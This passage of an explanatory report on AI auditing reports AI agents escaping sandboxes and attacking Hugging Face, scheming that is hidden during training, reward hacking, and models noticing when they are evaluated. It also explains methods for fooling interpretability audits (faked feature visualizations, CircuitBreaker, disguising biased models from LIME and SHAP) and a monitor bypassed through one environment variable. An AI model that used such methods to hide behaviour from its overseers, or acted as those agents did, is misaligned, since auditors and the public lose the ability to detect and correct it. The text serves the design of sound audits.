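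This attack barely changed the synthetic visualizations. One unit's top photographs were mostly goldfish, but its synthetic picture still suggested cats. An auditor who compared the two would notice the mismatch, as with the penguin.

Nanfack and colleagues also tested a case in which a company wants to keep a model that treats men and women differently, and a regulator will look at the top photographs for the model's units but has no gender labels for them. They retrained AlexNet so that 200 units related to people responded more evenly to the two gender groups. For one unit they illustrate, the top thirty photographs became almost twice as balanced, but the model's answers stayed about as biased as before. The gap between the two groups in how often the model recognized an actual baseball player was 76.92 percentage points before the retraining and 73.07 after. A regulator with gender labels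 could have measured that gap directly.

Earlier attacks faked either the synthetic pictures or the real photographs. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) introduces ProxPulse, an attack that fakes both. It raises a unit's activation for a chosen photograph and for everything close to it, so that the photograph ranks at the top and the synthetic procedure ends up nearby. Comparing the two kinds of picture then no longer reveals a mismatch. The researchers attacked whole layers of AlexNet and a layer of ResNet-50, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. However, nearly every unit in an attacked layer ended up with the same pictures, which would look odd to an auditor who checked more than a few units.

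ProxPulse also left traces in the network's circuits. A circuit here is the small set of connections in earlier layers that most strongly determines a unit's activation. The method that Nanfack and colleagues used scores each group of weights by how strongly the unit's activation depends on it, discards the low scorers, and diagrams the rest. For the unit they examined most closely, at least half of the components in each earlier layer of the diagram remained after the attack. When they kept only 30% of the weights, the unit's original picture came back. The attack had added a minor modification to a mostly intact mechanism.

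Nanfack and colleagues also attacked circuits. Their method, CircuitBreaker, roughly preserves a unit's picture but changes which earlier connections appear to matter. An auditor would see a familiar picture with a different but plausible explanation of what produces it. They tested the attack on ten units in each of three AlexNet layers, one unit at a time. The connections' new importance scores bore little relation to the old ones, except in the unit's own layer, and the network's accuracy stayed about the same. The attack worked less well when they tried to distort several circuits at once without losing accuracy, so an auditor who traces many circuits has a better chance against it than one who traces a few. Nanfack and colleagues left developing a defence to later work.

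### Disguising a biased model from LIME and SHAP

Attribution explanations have a similar weakness, and an attacker can exploit it without changing the internals of a neural network. LIME and SHAP both get their scores by running altered records through the model, and these records often look nothing like real people. For example, LIME's random changes might move a defendant's number of earlier convictions from 0 to −0.7.

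Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to disguise models that were as biased as possible. They imagine a company that must give customers and regulators black-box access before deploying a model. The model that it submits has three parts: a biased model f, a harmless-looking model h, and a detector that judges whether a record is real or altered. The submitted model e then works like this:

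e(x) = f(x) if the record x looks real, and h(x) otherwise

Real people get the biased decision. The explanation tool sends mostly altered records, so its output mainly describes h.

Slack and colleagues tried this on three datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Florida and their predicted risk of reoffending, the second dataset covers crime in 1,994 American communities, and the third covers 1,000 German loan applicants. For the first two, f used only race and h used one or two invented features unrelated to race. For the third, f used only gender and h used the size of the loan payments relative to income. The table gives the share of test records for which the explanation no longer ranked race or gender as the most important feature.

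| Dataset | LIME, one decoy feature | SHAP, one decoy feature | SHAP, two decoy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | Not tried |

In one COMPAS case, LIME gave race a score of −0.42 before the attack and 0 after it, while an invented feature's score rose from 0 to 0.42.

SHAP was harder to fool because its scores must add up to the whole gap between the model's output and its average output. If two decoys jointly decide the output, neither accounts for the gap alone, so SHAP spreads the credit over several features, including race. A company that disguised its model from SHAP this way would also lose some of the behaviour it was trying to keep. The model built to fool LIME made the same decision as f on every real test record, but the one built to fool SHAP agreed with f on 91% of the COMPAS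 records, 80% of the German ones and 75% of the communities.

Slack and colleagues found that the attack worked equally well when they changed the size of the neighborhood LIME uses around each record or the way it measures distance. Switching tools helped the auditor more, because a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, though models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The attack also depended on the detector's accuracy. On COMPAS, LIME was very easy to fool once the detector was reasonably accurate, whereas hiding race completely from SHAP required a very accurate one.

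An auditor with real records could ignore the explanations. The model built to fool LIME still decided every real case by race alone, so she would only have to run the records through it and compare the results by race. Bordt and colleagues' advice to test the system directly would have worked here.

### What an auditor could still notice

Several of these attacks leave the model's bad behaviour visible to ordinary tests. The weapon detector lets through every assault rifle, so an auditor could easily find the flaw without any interpretability tool by testing photographs of rifles, but only if she thought to do so. People use interpretability tools largely to discover problems they didn't think to test for, and those are the cases where a developer with something to hide benefits most from misleading the tools.

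The small losses of accuracy may not help an auditor detect manipulation, because she usually receives only the altered network. Researchers can report that a network fell from 76.13% to 75.13% because they have both versions, but an auditor who sees only 75.13% has no reason to expect a higher score. The developer could show her the earlier version, but she would then be relying on the party she is checking.

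Using several tools is more promising. Each attack in this section targeted particular tools, and a different tool often exposed it. The auditor caught attacks by comparing the penguin with the rifle photographs, switching from LIME to SHAP, and tracing the circuits behind a ProxPulse picture. But this protection lasts only until the developer learns which tools the auditor combines. Attacks on images progressed this way between 2023 and 2024, as researchers first faked the synthetic pictures and the photographs separately, then both together, and then the circuits. Geirhos and colleagues expect this to continue because they think an auditor can easily build a detector for a known method of fooling, but the number of possible methods is vast.

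For language models, developers can likewise train a model so that tools which read its internal activations miss a behaviour that is still there.

Geirhos and colleagues doubt that their scenario will arise often, and they add that most developers have good intentions. They still conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable tool for auditing a model someone else trained, because a tool's reliability should not depend on the developer's good intentions. These positions are compatible if assuming an adversarial developer is a rule for designing audits rather than a prediction about how developers usually behave.

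A lack of resources probably isn't what keeps such attacks rare. Geirhos and colleagues needed no special computing power. For the weapon detector, Bareeva and colleagues preserved the network's normal behaviour using 0.1% of a standard image collection and a few hundred extra photographs, though they needed some trial and error to balance a convincing fake against an accurate network. A company that can train a commercial model has the resources to do this, so the main uncertainty is whether it would want to.

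## The case for cooperative audits, and the evaluator agreements of 2026

Advocates of cooperative audits, which presume an honest developer, argue that asking for the developer's help uncovers more mistakes. They reason that most defects are accidents, that only the developer can supply the access needed to find them, that developers share less when they feel like suspects, and that deliberate deception is rare and punishable. If all four premises are true, an auditor who plans for deceit misses real defects to guard against something that seldom happens.

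### Most defects are accidents

Many of the flaws that have come to light inside AI companies look like oversights. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw this work found. The monitor covered only activity that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read from the computer they run on, gave an agent's activity a different label, so the monitor could miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Nobody at Anthropic had an evident reason to want it there.

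Other incidents fit the same pattern. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the sandbox meant to contain them during testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its own models had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and entered other organisations' systems. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Even if he is right, he is describing recklessness, not a plan to deceive an auditor.

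This evidence covers only defects that companies disclosed, outsiders found by chance, or invited evaluators found. It would therefore exclude any defect that a company successfully concealed.

A developer can also hide a defect that it introduced by accident. Suppose a company learns two weeks before launch that its hospital assistant invents doses for rare drugs, and that a repair would take three months. Telling the auditor would now cost the company money. How a defect began therefore matters less to the auditor than whether the developer already knows about it.

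### Only the developer can supply the access

Some problems are visible only in records that the developer holds. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stage of training OpenAI's model o3, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. They also describe how scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aim, can increase during training and then become hidden because the model learns to word its reasoning innocently. An auditor who receives only the finished model may find no trace of it. Apollo Research therefore wants third parties to assess training runs by examining intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards that shaped it, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

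The developer's own staff can't be relied on to find everything in these records. Anthropic trained a model, "Hacker-Opus", that sought reward by exploiting flaws in its tasks. The company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although the same version showed a strong tendency to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. An outsider with the same access might have thought of another test.

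A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely. Charnock and colleagues doubt this would work well, because companies constantly update their tools and permissions and an outsider would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original.

All this shows that auditors need access, but not that they need the developer's goodwill to get it. The law requires nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses to admit inspectors. AI companies can currently decide how much access to give most evaluators, so relying on goodwill is the practical option for now, but legislators could change that. A developer that opens its records voluntarily also chooses which records to open. Evaluators on site have some protection against this, since they can compare what the company gives them with what they see there.

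### A suspected company shares less

Companies have several reasons to keep evaluators at a distance. An evaluator working on site may overhear conversations about unrelated products, and employees may tell her things they would never put in a document. Charnock and colleagues also point to legal risk. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of its data. While audits are voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing one. Charnock and colleagues fear that fewer companies will take part, or that evaluators will get shallower access. An auditor who arrives expecting fraud would presumably make companies more reluctant.

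Evaluators have learned a lot through friendly arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly, tested each other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Each company ran its in-house tests for tendencies such as flattery, self-preservation and helping people do harm, with some of the safeguards around the models switched off. It is hard to imagine either company agreeing to this if the other had announced that it was looking for fraud.

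But any finding exposes a company to leaks, lawsuits and bad publicity, whether or not the auditor trusted the company beforehand. Some precautions against deceit also require no extra disclosure. An auditor learns no additional trade secrets by keeping her test questions to herself, or by drawing her own random sample of transcripts instead of accepting the company's. The chilling effect is a plausible prediction, but nobody has measured how much less companies share with sceptical auditors than with trusting ones.

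Friendly terms also limit what the public learns. The companies in METR's report approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Charnock and colleagues mention that developers could even have exit clauses letting them withdraw from an evaluation before publication. If companies used such clauses whenever the findings were bad, only favorable reports would be published, and readers could learn very little from them.

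### Deliberate deception is rare and punishable

Outright deception is probably uncommon. A scheme to fool an auditor usually needs several people, any of whom may later resign and talk. A company caught deceiving an auditor could face lawsuits and lose the customers who had relied on the report. Honest mistakes take no effort and happen often.

No one has counted how often companies deceive evaluators, though, and a count would miss the deceptions that succeeded. The present rate may also be a poor guide to the future. Until recently, very little depended on an outside evaluation of an AI model, so a company gained little by cheating on one. If hospitals start to buy only models with a clean report, or regulators require one for release, companies will gain more by cheating.

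The appeal to punishment is also incomplete, because penalties deter only if somebody detects the offence, and an audit that presumes honesty isn't designed to do that. Advocates of cooperative audits therefore have to rely on whistleblowers, journalists or prosecutors to catch dishonest companies. That may be a reasonable division of labour, but cooperative audits are then safe only where those people do their jobs.

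### What a clean report is worth

Some invented figures show how much the rate of deception matters. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 models and one in ten has a hidden defect. An honest audit finds 80% of defects and never fails a sound model. It fails 80 models and passes 920, of which 900 are sound and 20 defective. A buyer who sees a clean report therefore faces a 2.2% chance (20/920) of a defect, compared with 10% before the audit.

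Now suppose a share m of the developers with defective models manipulate the audit successfully. All of their models pass, and so do 20% of the other defective ones, so 100m + 20(1 − m) = 20 + 80m defective models receive clean reports.

| Developers with defects who manipulate | Defective models that pass | All models that pass | Chance of a defect despite a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
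| 10% | 28 | 928 | 3.0% |
| 50% | 60 | 960 | 6.3% |
| All | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |

In the last row, the clean report is useless, because the buyer faces the same 10% chance of a defect as before the audit. The second row, where one in ten developers manipulates, supports the cooperative side. Stopping all manipulation would lower the risk from 3.0% to 2.2%, while better tools that found 90% of honest developers' defects would lower it to 2.1% without stopping any manipulation. An auditor who believes manipulation is this rare can sensibly spend her budget on finding mistakes.

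The comparison changes if companies share less with an audit designed against deceit. An audit that nobody can manipulate might then find only 60% of defects. Of the 940 models it passes, 40 would be defective, so the risk is 4.3% whatever the developers do. The cooperative audit does better as long as 20 + 80m is less than 40, which means that fewer than a quarter of the developers with defects manipulate it. If companies share more and the manipulation-proof audit finds 76% of defects, the threshold falls to 5%. So the two sides could agree about how honest developers are and still disagree about which audit to use, because they differ about how much disclosure an auditor loses by taking precautions.

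The example also treats all defects alike. A developer that doesn't know about a defect has little reason to manipulate anything, so manipulators will mostly be hiding known faults that would be expensive to fix. In the 10% row, 28 defective models get clean reports. The audit missed 18 of them without any manipulation, and developers hid the defects in the other ten. If those ten include the most dangerous faults, the rise from 2.2% to 3.0% considerably understates the harm.

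### Auditing games

The 80% detection rate was invented. The closest thing to a measurement of real detection rates comes from auditing games, in which one group of researchers deliberately gives a model a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the supposed errors of reward models, which are the programs that score a model's answers during training. If a reward model was said to overrate recipes containing chocolate, the language model added chocolate to its recipes. Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing what the flaw was.

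Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only query the model, had no training data, and failed. Four teams is a small sample, but the result fits the claim that auditors with deep access find things that outside testing misses.

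It also shows how much the success depended on an honest developer. The researchers hid the objective in the model but gave the teams training data that still contained the documents that had taught the model about the reward models' errors. A developer that wanted to hide the objective would have removed those documents. The game therefore tested whether auditors can find a flaw when the developer is open about everything except the answer. This is a fair model of an accident, in which the evidence is available but nobody has noticed it.

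*AuditBench*, a larger 2026 benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, suggests a more modest role for interpretability tools. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users out of flattery or secretly favouring some country, and each trained not to confess when asked. An AI agent audited the models with various sets of tools. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts and looked only at the answers. Several tools that had done well on their own didn't help the agent much. Deep access evidently doesn't guarantee a better audit, though human teams may use internal tools better than the agent did.

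### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack tested a cooperative audit under much harder conditions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, sent three researchers to OpenAI in July and August 2026. The researchers had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They asked OpenAI's staff how the datasets were produced and requested a fuller set of transcripts when they saw the first set's limits. They identified a drive to understand how the program that scored the agents worked as one of the agents' main motives.

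The investigators acknowledged that they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues' summary of their report. They also had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An incident involving many AI agents may be too large for a small team to audit in six days, however helpful the company is.

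OpenAI could have misled the team, because it supplied almost all the evidence about what the agents did. The investigators noticed gaps in the records, but they could not have noticed the clean removal of a whole group of transcripts unless something else referred to them. There is no sign that OpenAI did this. The attack was already public, so the company couldn't hide that it had happened, and it had its own reasons for wanting an explanation. OpenAI wrote that it had temporarily slowed model development because of the incident and had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The company might still have wished to play down how badly its own monitoring had performed, and on that question the team depended on its honesty.

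### The embedded-evaluator agreements

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access lasting more than a few days. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues take such access to mean the same access that the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers have, including to systems, staff and documents.

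Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would lead the embedded evaluation work. This will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's" and would observe models during training, but that many details were still open.

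OpenAI's arrangements are more specific. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors, each with a different task.

| Assessor | Task | Access and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected released and unreleased models, training data, records of flagged behaviour |
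| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) that existing tests may have missed; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Samples of intermediate models, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
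| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Analyse the models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Of the four, only Goodfire has an announced task that centres on interpretability tools, but its work resembles an audit the least. OpenAI says that the findings are mainly for its own researchers to use in making improvements, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, comments that this looks a lot like contract work. Presuming an honest developer is reasonable for such work. A company that asks for help debugging its own model gains nothing by supplying a doctored one, so the visualization and attribution attacks described earlier would be pointless. The presumption would become risky if OpenAI or its customers later cited Goodfire's findings as proof that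 a model is safe.

The other three assessors intend the public to rely on their conclusions, so the five questions about an audit regime apply to them fully.

#### Choosing and paying the assessor

OpenAI chose all four assessors and must approve each staff member Transluce sends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary concerns, but a company could also use this right to keep out a troublesome investigator.

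The financial terms are better for independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes a similar general policy of accepting no compensation for risk assessments, though companies have given METR access to their models and free tokens to use them. An unpaid assessor can't lose a fee by reporting bad news, but it can lose access, which may matter more to an organisation that studies the newest models.

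Anthropic's arrangement involves far more money, as it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation. Accenture also advises businesses and governments on using AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI's good reputation. Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

#### Deciding what the assessor sees

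OpenAI makes the final decision about access in each of the agreements whose terms are public. Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

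An honest company would follow this rule, but an auditor can't easily catch a dishonest one breaking it. Nearly everything inside an AI company has some connection with security or intellectual property, and an assessor who hasn't seen a document can't judge whether the reason for withholding it is genuine. Charnock and colleagues would instead have the developer give evaluators whatever they request, unless it has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is.

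Contact with employees is even more restricted. OpenAI selects the authorised staff with whom Apollo may speak, although Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR. An engineer who wanted to tell the assessors about a concealed test result would therefore have to do so with her employer's knowledge. This rule does little harm if the company also wants the fault found, but much more if it does not, which is when her information would be most valuable.

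#### Knowing the tests in advance

The assessors will work on OpenAI's premises, and Transluce will use devices there that OpenAI provides. The company could therefore learn what the assessors are looking for during the audit. This risk comes partly from protecting trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed devices, activity logs and checks on what evaluators take home, which are sensible protections against leaks. But the company would also see the evaluators' test questions in the same logs. None of the agreements had an obvious solution to this conflict when OpenAI announced them.

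Secrecy matters less for some of the tasks. Transluce is assessing tests that OpenAI wrote, so there is little to keep secret, though Transluce can also bring some tests of its own. METR will set its own priorities for searching the training run, within the agreed limits, and will examine records and saved models that OpenAI has already produced. To defeat METR's assessment, OpenAI would have to falsify existing material, which is harder and more incriminating than training a future model to pass.

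#### Relying on the company's statements

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the outage. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn that it refused an attestation, but not what the attestation would have confirmed, unless Apollo's explanation can convey that. The rule protects the company against a mistaken or malicious employee, but it also lets the company veto an employee's testimony. If OpenAI does attest, the published finding depends on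 the company's word, which is useful evidence when the company is admitting a problem but weak evidence when it is making a reassuring claim.

#### What happens if the company misleads

Publicity is the main sanction. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the pilot the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If it disagrees with OpenAI, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. These remedies address refusals, which an assessor can see, but do little about a false document that looks genuine.

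OpenAI's rights over publication limit the sanction. The company sees Transluce's report before release and can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under a similar provision in its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask for the removal even of evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes earlier principles in which OpenAI asked for time to correct problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is standard practice for security flaws, since publishing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers.

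Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which include the models that attacked Hugging Face. If Transluce discovers that the tests fail on such a model, the committee will find out, but the public won't learn about it from Transluce's report.

### The dispute over employee-like access

The main complaint about OpenAI's agreements is that they give less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Casual messages often reveal which systems are unreliable, so even an audit that presumes honesty loses useful context without them. The loss is larger for an audit that doesn't presume honesty, because staff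 write these messages without an auditor in mind and a company would find it hard to falsify years of them consistently.

Mother Jones made a similar case, though its publisher is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. It pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written then that outside investigators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee has.

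The assessors agree with the critics on the central point. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo called its pilot a first step towards broader rights. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the agreements, because the partners are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily, but should also recognize that the agreements don't fulfil the promise.

OpenAI has defended the depth of the access without claiming that it matches an employee's. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The spokesperson also said assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI presented the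 agreements as support for its commitments under the September White House accord. Mowshowitz reads this as a way to avoid comparison with Altman's stronger pledge.

Anthropic also raised the lack of standards, and it is a fair point. An assessor with unlimited access to a company's messages and code could accidentally do real damage, and a pilot is a sensible way to find out what works. But the lack of standards is a weaker explanation for why employees need permission to speak, since other industries have hosted inspectors for decades and could have served as a model.

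The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio, he argued that embedding can work only if outsiders have the same access as staff and aren't brought in for one defined task. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

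The timing makes the dismissals look bad, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI fired the three for their views on evaluators. Former employees in a dispute with a company may also judge it harshly. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they matter to the case for cooperative audits, which relies on insiders to expose the rare dishonest company. Insiders are less likely to speak to an auditor if they think they could be fired for it.

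Transluce's six-week pilot should provide the first evidence of how the agreements work in practice. Its list of granted and refused requests will show which documents and models OpenAI was willing to open to an assessor it had chosen. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

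## The case for designing audits against a dishonest developer

The clean-report example assumed that a fixed share of developers manipulate their audits. People who want audits designed against dishonesty argue that this share depends partly on what developers expect auditors to notice. If they are right, an auditor who skips precautions because most developers are honest may make dishonesty more common.

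The argument for designing audits against a dishonest developer has four premises: developers gain from a clean report, they can alter what an auditor's tools show, an audit that can't detect such changes encourages them, and a false clean report does serious harm. Critics reply that penalties and lost reputation outweigh the gain, that a cover-up would require too many people to stay silent, and that nobody has caught a developer doing this.

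### What a company stands to gain

Companies rarely publish what passing a test is worth to them, but Reuters obtained internal Meta documents that come close to estimating it. Its stories about fraudulent adverts on Facebook and Instagram are collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Regulators in several countries wanted Meta to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta's staff estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could also cut revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion based on 2024 revenue. Meta therefore had a large financial incentive to satisfy regulators without verifying every advertiser.

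Meta also compared its gains with the likely penalties. It earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk, and it concluded in a November 2024 document that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. In another document, it anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. A Meta spokesman said the documents gave a selective and distorted view, and denied that the company's policy was to act only when forced.

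These figures suggest that penalties often fail to deter because they are too small. Taiwan set much larger ones. It ordered platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

Taiwan's success supports the critics, since a large company did respond to the threat of punishment. But the offence was fairly easy to prove, because an advertiser has either passed an identity check or not. An auditor would find it much harder to prove that a developer had doctored a model. Like a fine, the loss of customers' trust punishes a company only if somebody discovers the deception.

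### Who would have to keep quiet

The critics' argument that a deception is hard to keep secret is strong when the scheme needs many people. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. If thirty people know, the chance of exposure within a year is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If three people know, it is about 6%.

Altering a model to mislead a known tool probably needs only a small group. Small teams of researchers have faked feature visualizations, and a company could hide the purpose from most of the staff involved. An engineer told to make some units "more interpretable" may not realise she is helping to deceive anyone. A larger deception, such as keeping a whole dangerous model secret, would need many more people to stay quiet.

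Whistleblowers therefore protect against some deceptions much better than others, and auditors can't count on them for the kind that concerns interpretability tools.

### An inspection game

Game theorists call a situation like this an inspection game. One side decides whether to break a rule, and the other decides how hard to look. Take a developer that knows its model has a defect. If it is honest, it fails the audit and gains nothing. If it manipulates the audit, it gains g, but with probability d somebody detects the manipulation and the developer pays a penalty P. Its expected profit from cheating is:

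g − d × P

Cheating pays when the gain, g, is greater than the chance of detection, d, times the penalty, P. If g is $50 million and P is $500 million, both invented figures, cheating pays whenever d is below 10%. At 5%, the developer expects to make 50 − 25 = $25 million. At 20%, it expects to lose $50 million. If a developer that gets caught also forfeits the gain, the threshold falls to 9.1%.

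A higher penalty can deter a developer even when the chance of detection is low. With a penalty of $5 billion, a 1% chance would be enough. But no penalty deters a developer that has no chance of getting caught. A court may also refuse to impose a heavy penalty without proof of intent, which Zweers and colleagues think AI's opacity makes very hard to obtain. They add opacity to three older conditions for fraud: pressure, opportunity and a way to rationalize the act. An audit that takes the developer's word leaves the developer an opportunity to commit fraud.

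Developers differ in how much they would gain from cheating. Suppose the gains for developers with a known defect are spread evenly from $0 to $200 million, and the penalty is still $500 million. The last column assumes that half of these developers would never cheat, whatever the profit.

| Chance of detection | Cheating pays if the gain exceeds | Share who would profit by cheating | Share who cheat if half never would |
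|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | $25 million | 88% | 44% |
| 10% | $50 million | 75% | 38% |
| 20% | $100 million | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | $200 million | 0% | 0% |

The developers have the same characters in every row, but the share who cheat falls from half to none as the audit improves. So auditors who see little cheating under strict audits can't conclude that they would see equally little under trusting ones.

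The table is also consistent with the opposite view. If 95% of developers would never cheat, the last column would start at 5%, and the auditor might reasonably spend her effort elsewhere. Some companies may also behave well out of habit rather than calculation, and suspicion might weaken that habit. The game doesn't account for this effect.

Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the detection probability in one kind of audit, in which the company answers queries and might falsify some of the answers. The auditor hides k check queries, whose true answers she already knows, among n queries in total. If the company falsifies m answers, the chance of catching it is:

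d = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that the company can't tell a check from an ordinary query. With 400 queries, two falsified answers and 20 perfectly disguised checks, d is 9.5%, so in the example above cheating would still be slightly worthwhile for the company. With 100 checks, d is 39%. The auditor can also force the company to falsify more answers. With 20 falsified answers, d is 64% even with only 20 checks.

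This method would not catch a developer that doctors the model itself and gives customers the same doctored model, because every check query would return the answer the auditor expects. Against a fooling circuit, a switch in the network that detects visualizations, d would be zero unless the auditor looked for something else.

An auditor doesn't have to search for manipulation in every audit. If a thorough search catches it half the time, searching one audit in five at random gives a 10% chance of detection. Random searches are hard to sustain, because once they have deterred everyone, they find nothing, and a manager may cut them as wasteful.

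Suppose a search costs $1 million and catching a manipulated model prevents $200 million of harm. A search that detects manipulation half the time pays for itself only if more than 1% of audited developers cheat. If the auditor searches only when it seems worthwhile, cheating will tend to settle around 1%. A heavier penalty would let the auditor search less often but wouldn't reduce cheating. An auditor who commits in advance to a fixed rate of searches, and keeps to it even when searches find nothing, can push cheating lower.

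### Three tests that companies gamed

Volkswagen is a well-documented case of a company tailoring its product to a test. It sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognized an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which together closely matched the official test procedure, according to an agency notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

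Like Volkswagen's switch, the fooling circuit detects an examination and changes to a different behaviour. Volkswagen could build its switch because it knew the test in advance, just as a developer knows a standard interpretability tool in advance.

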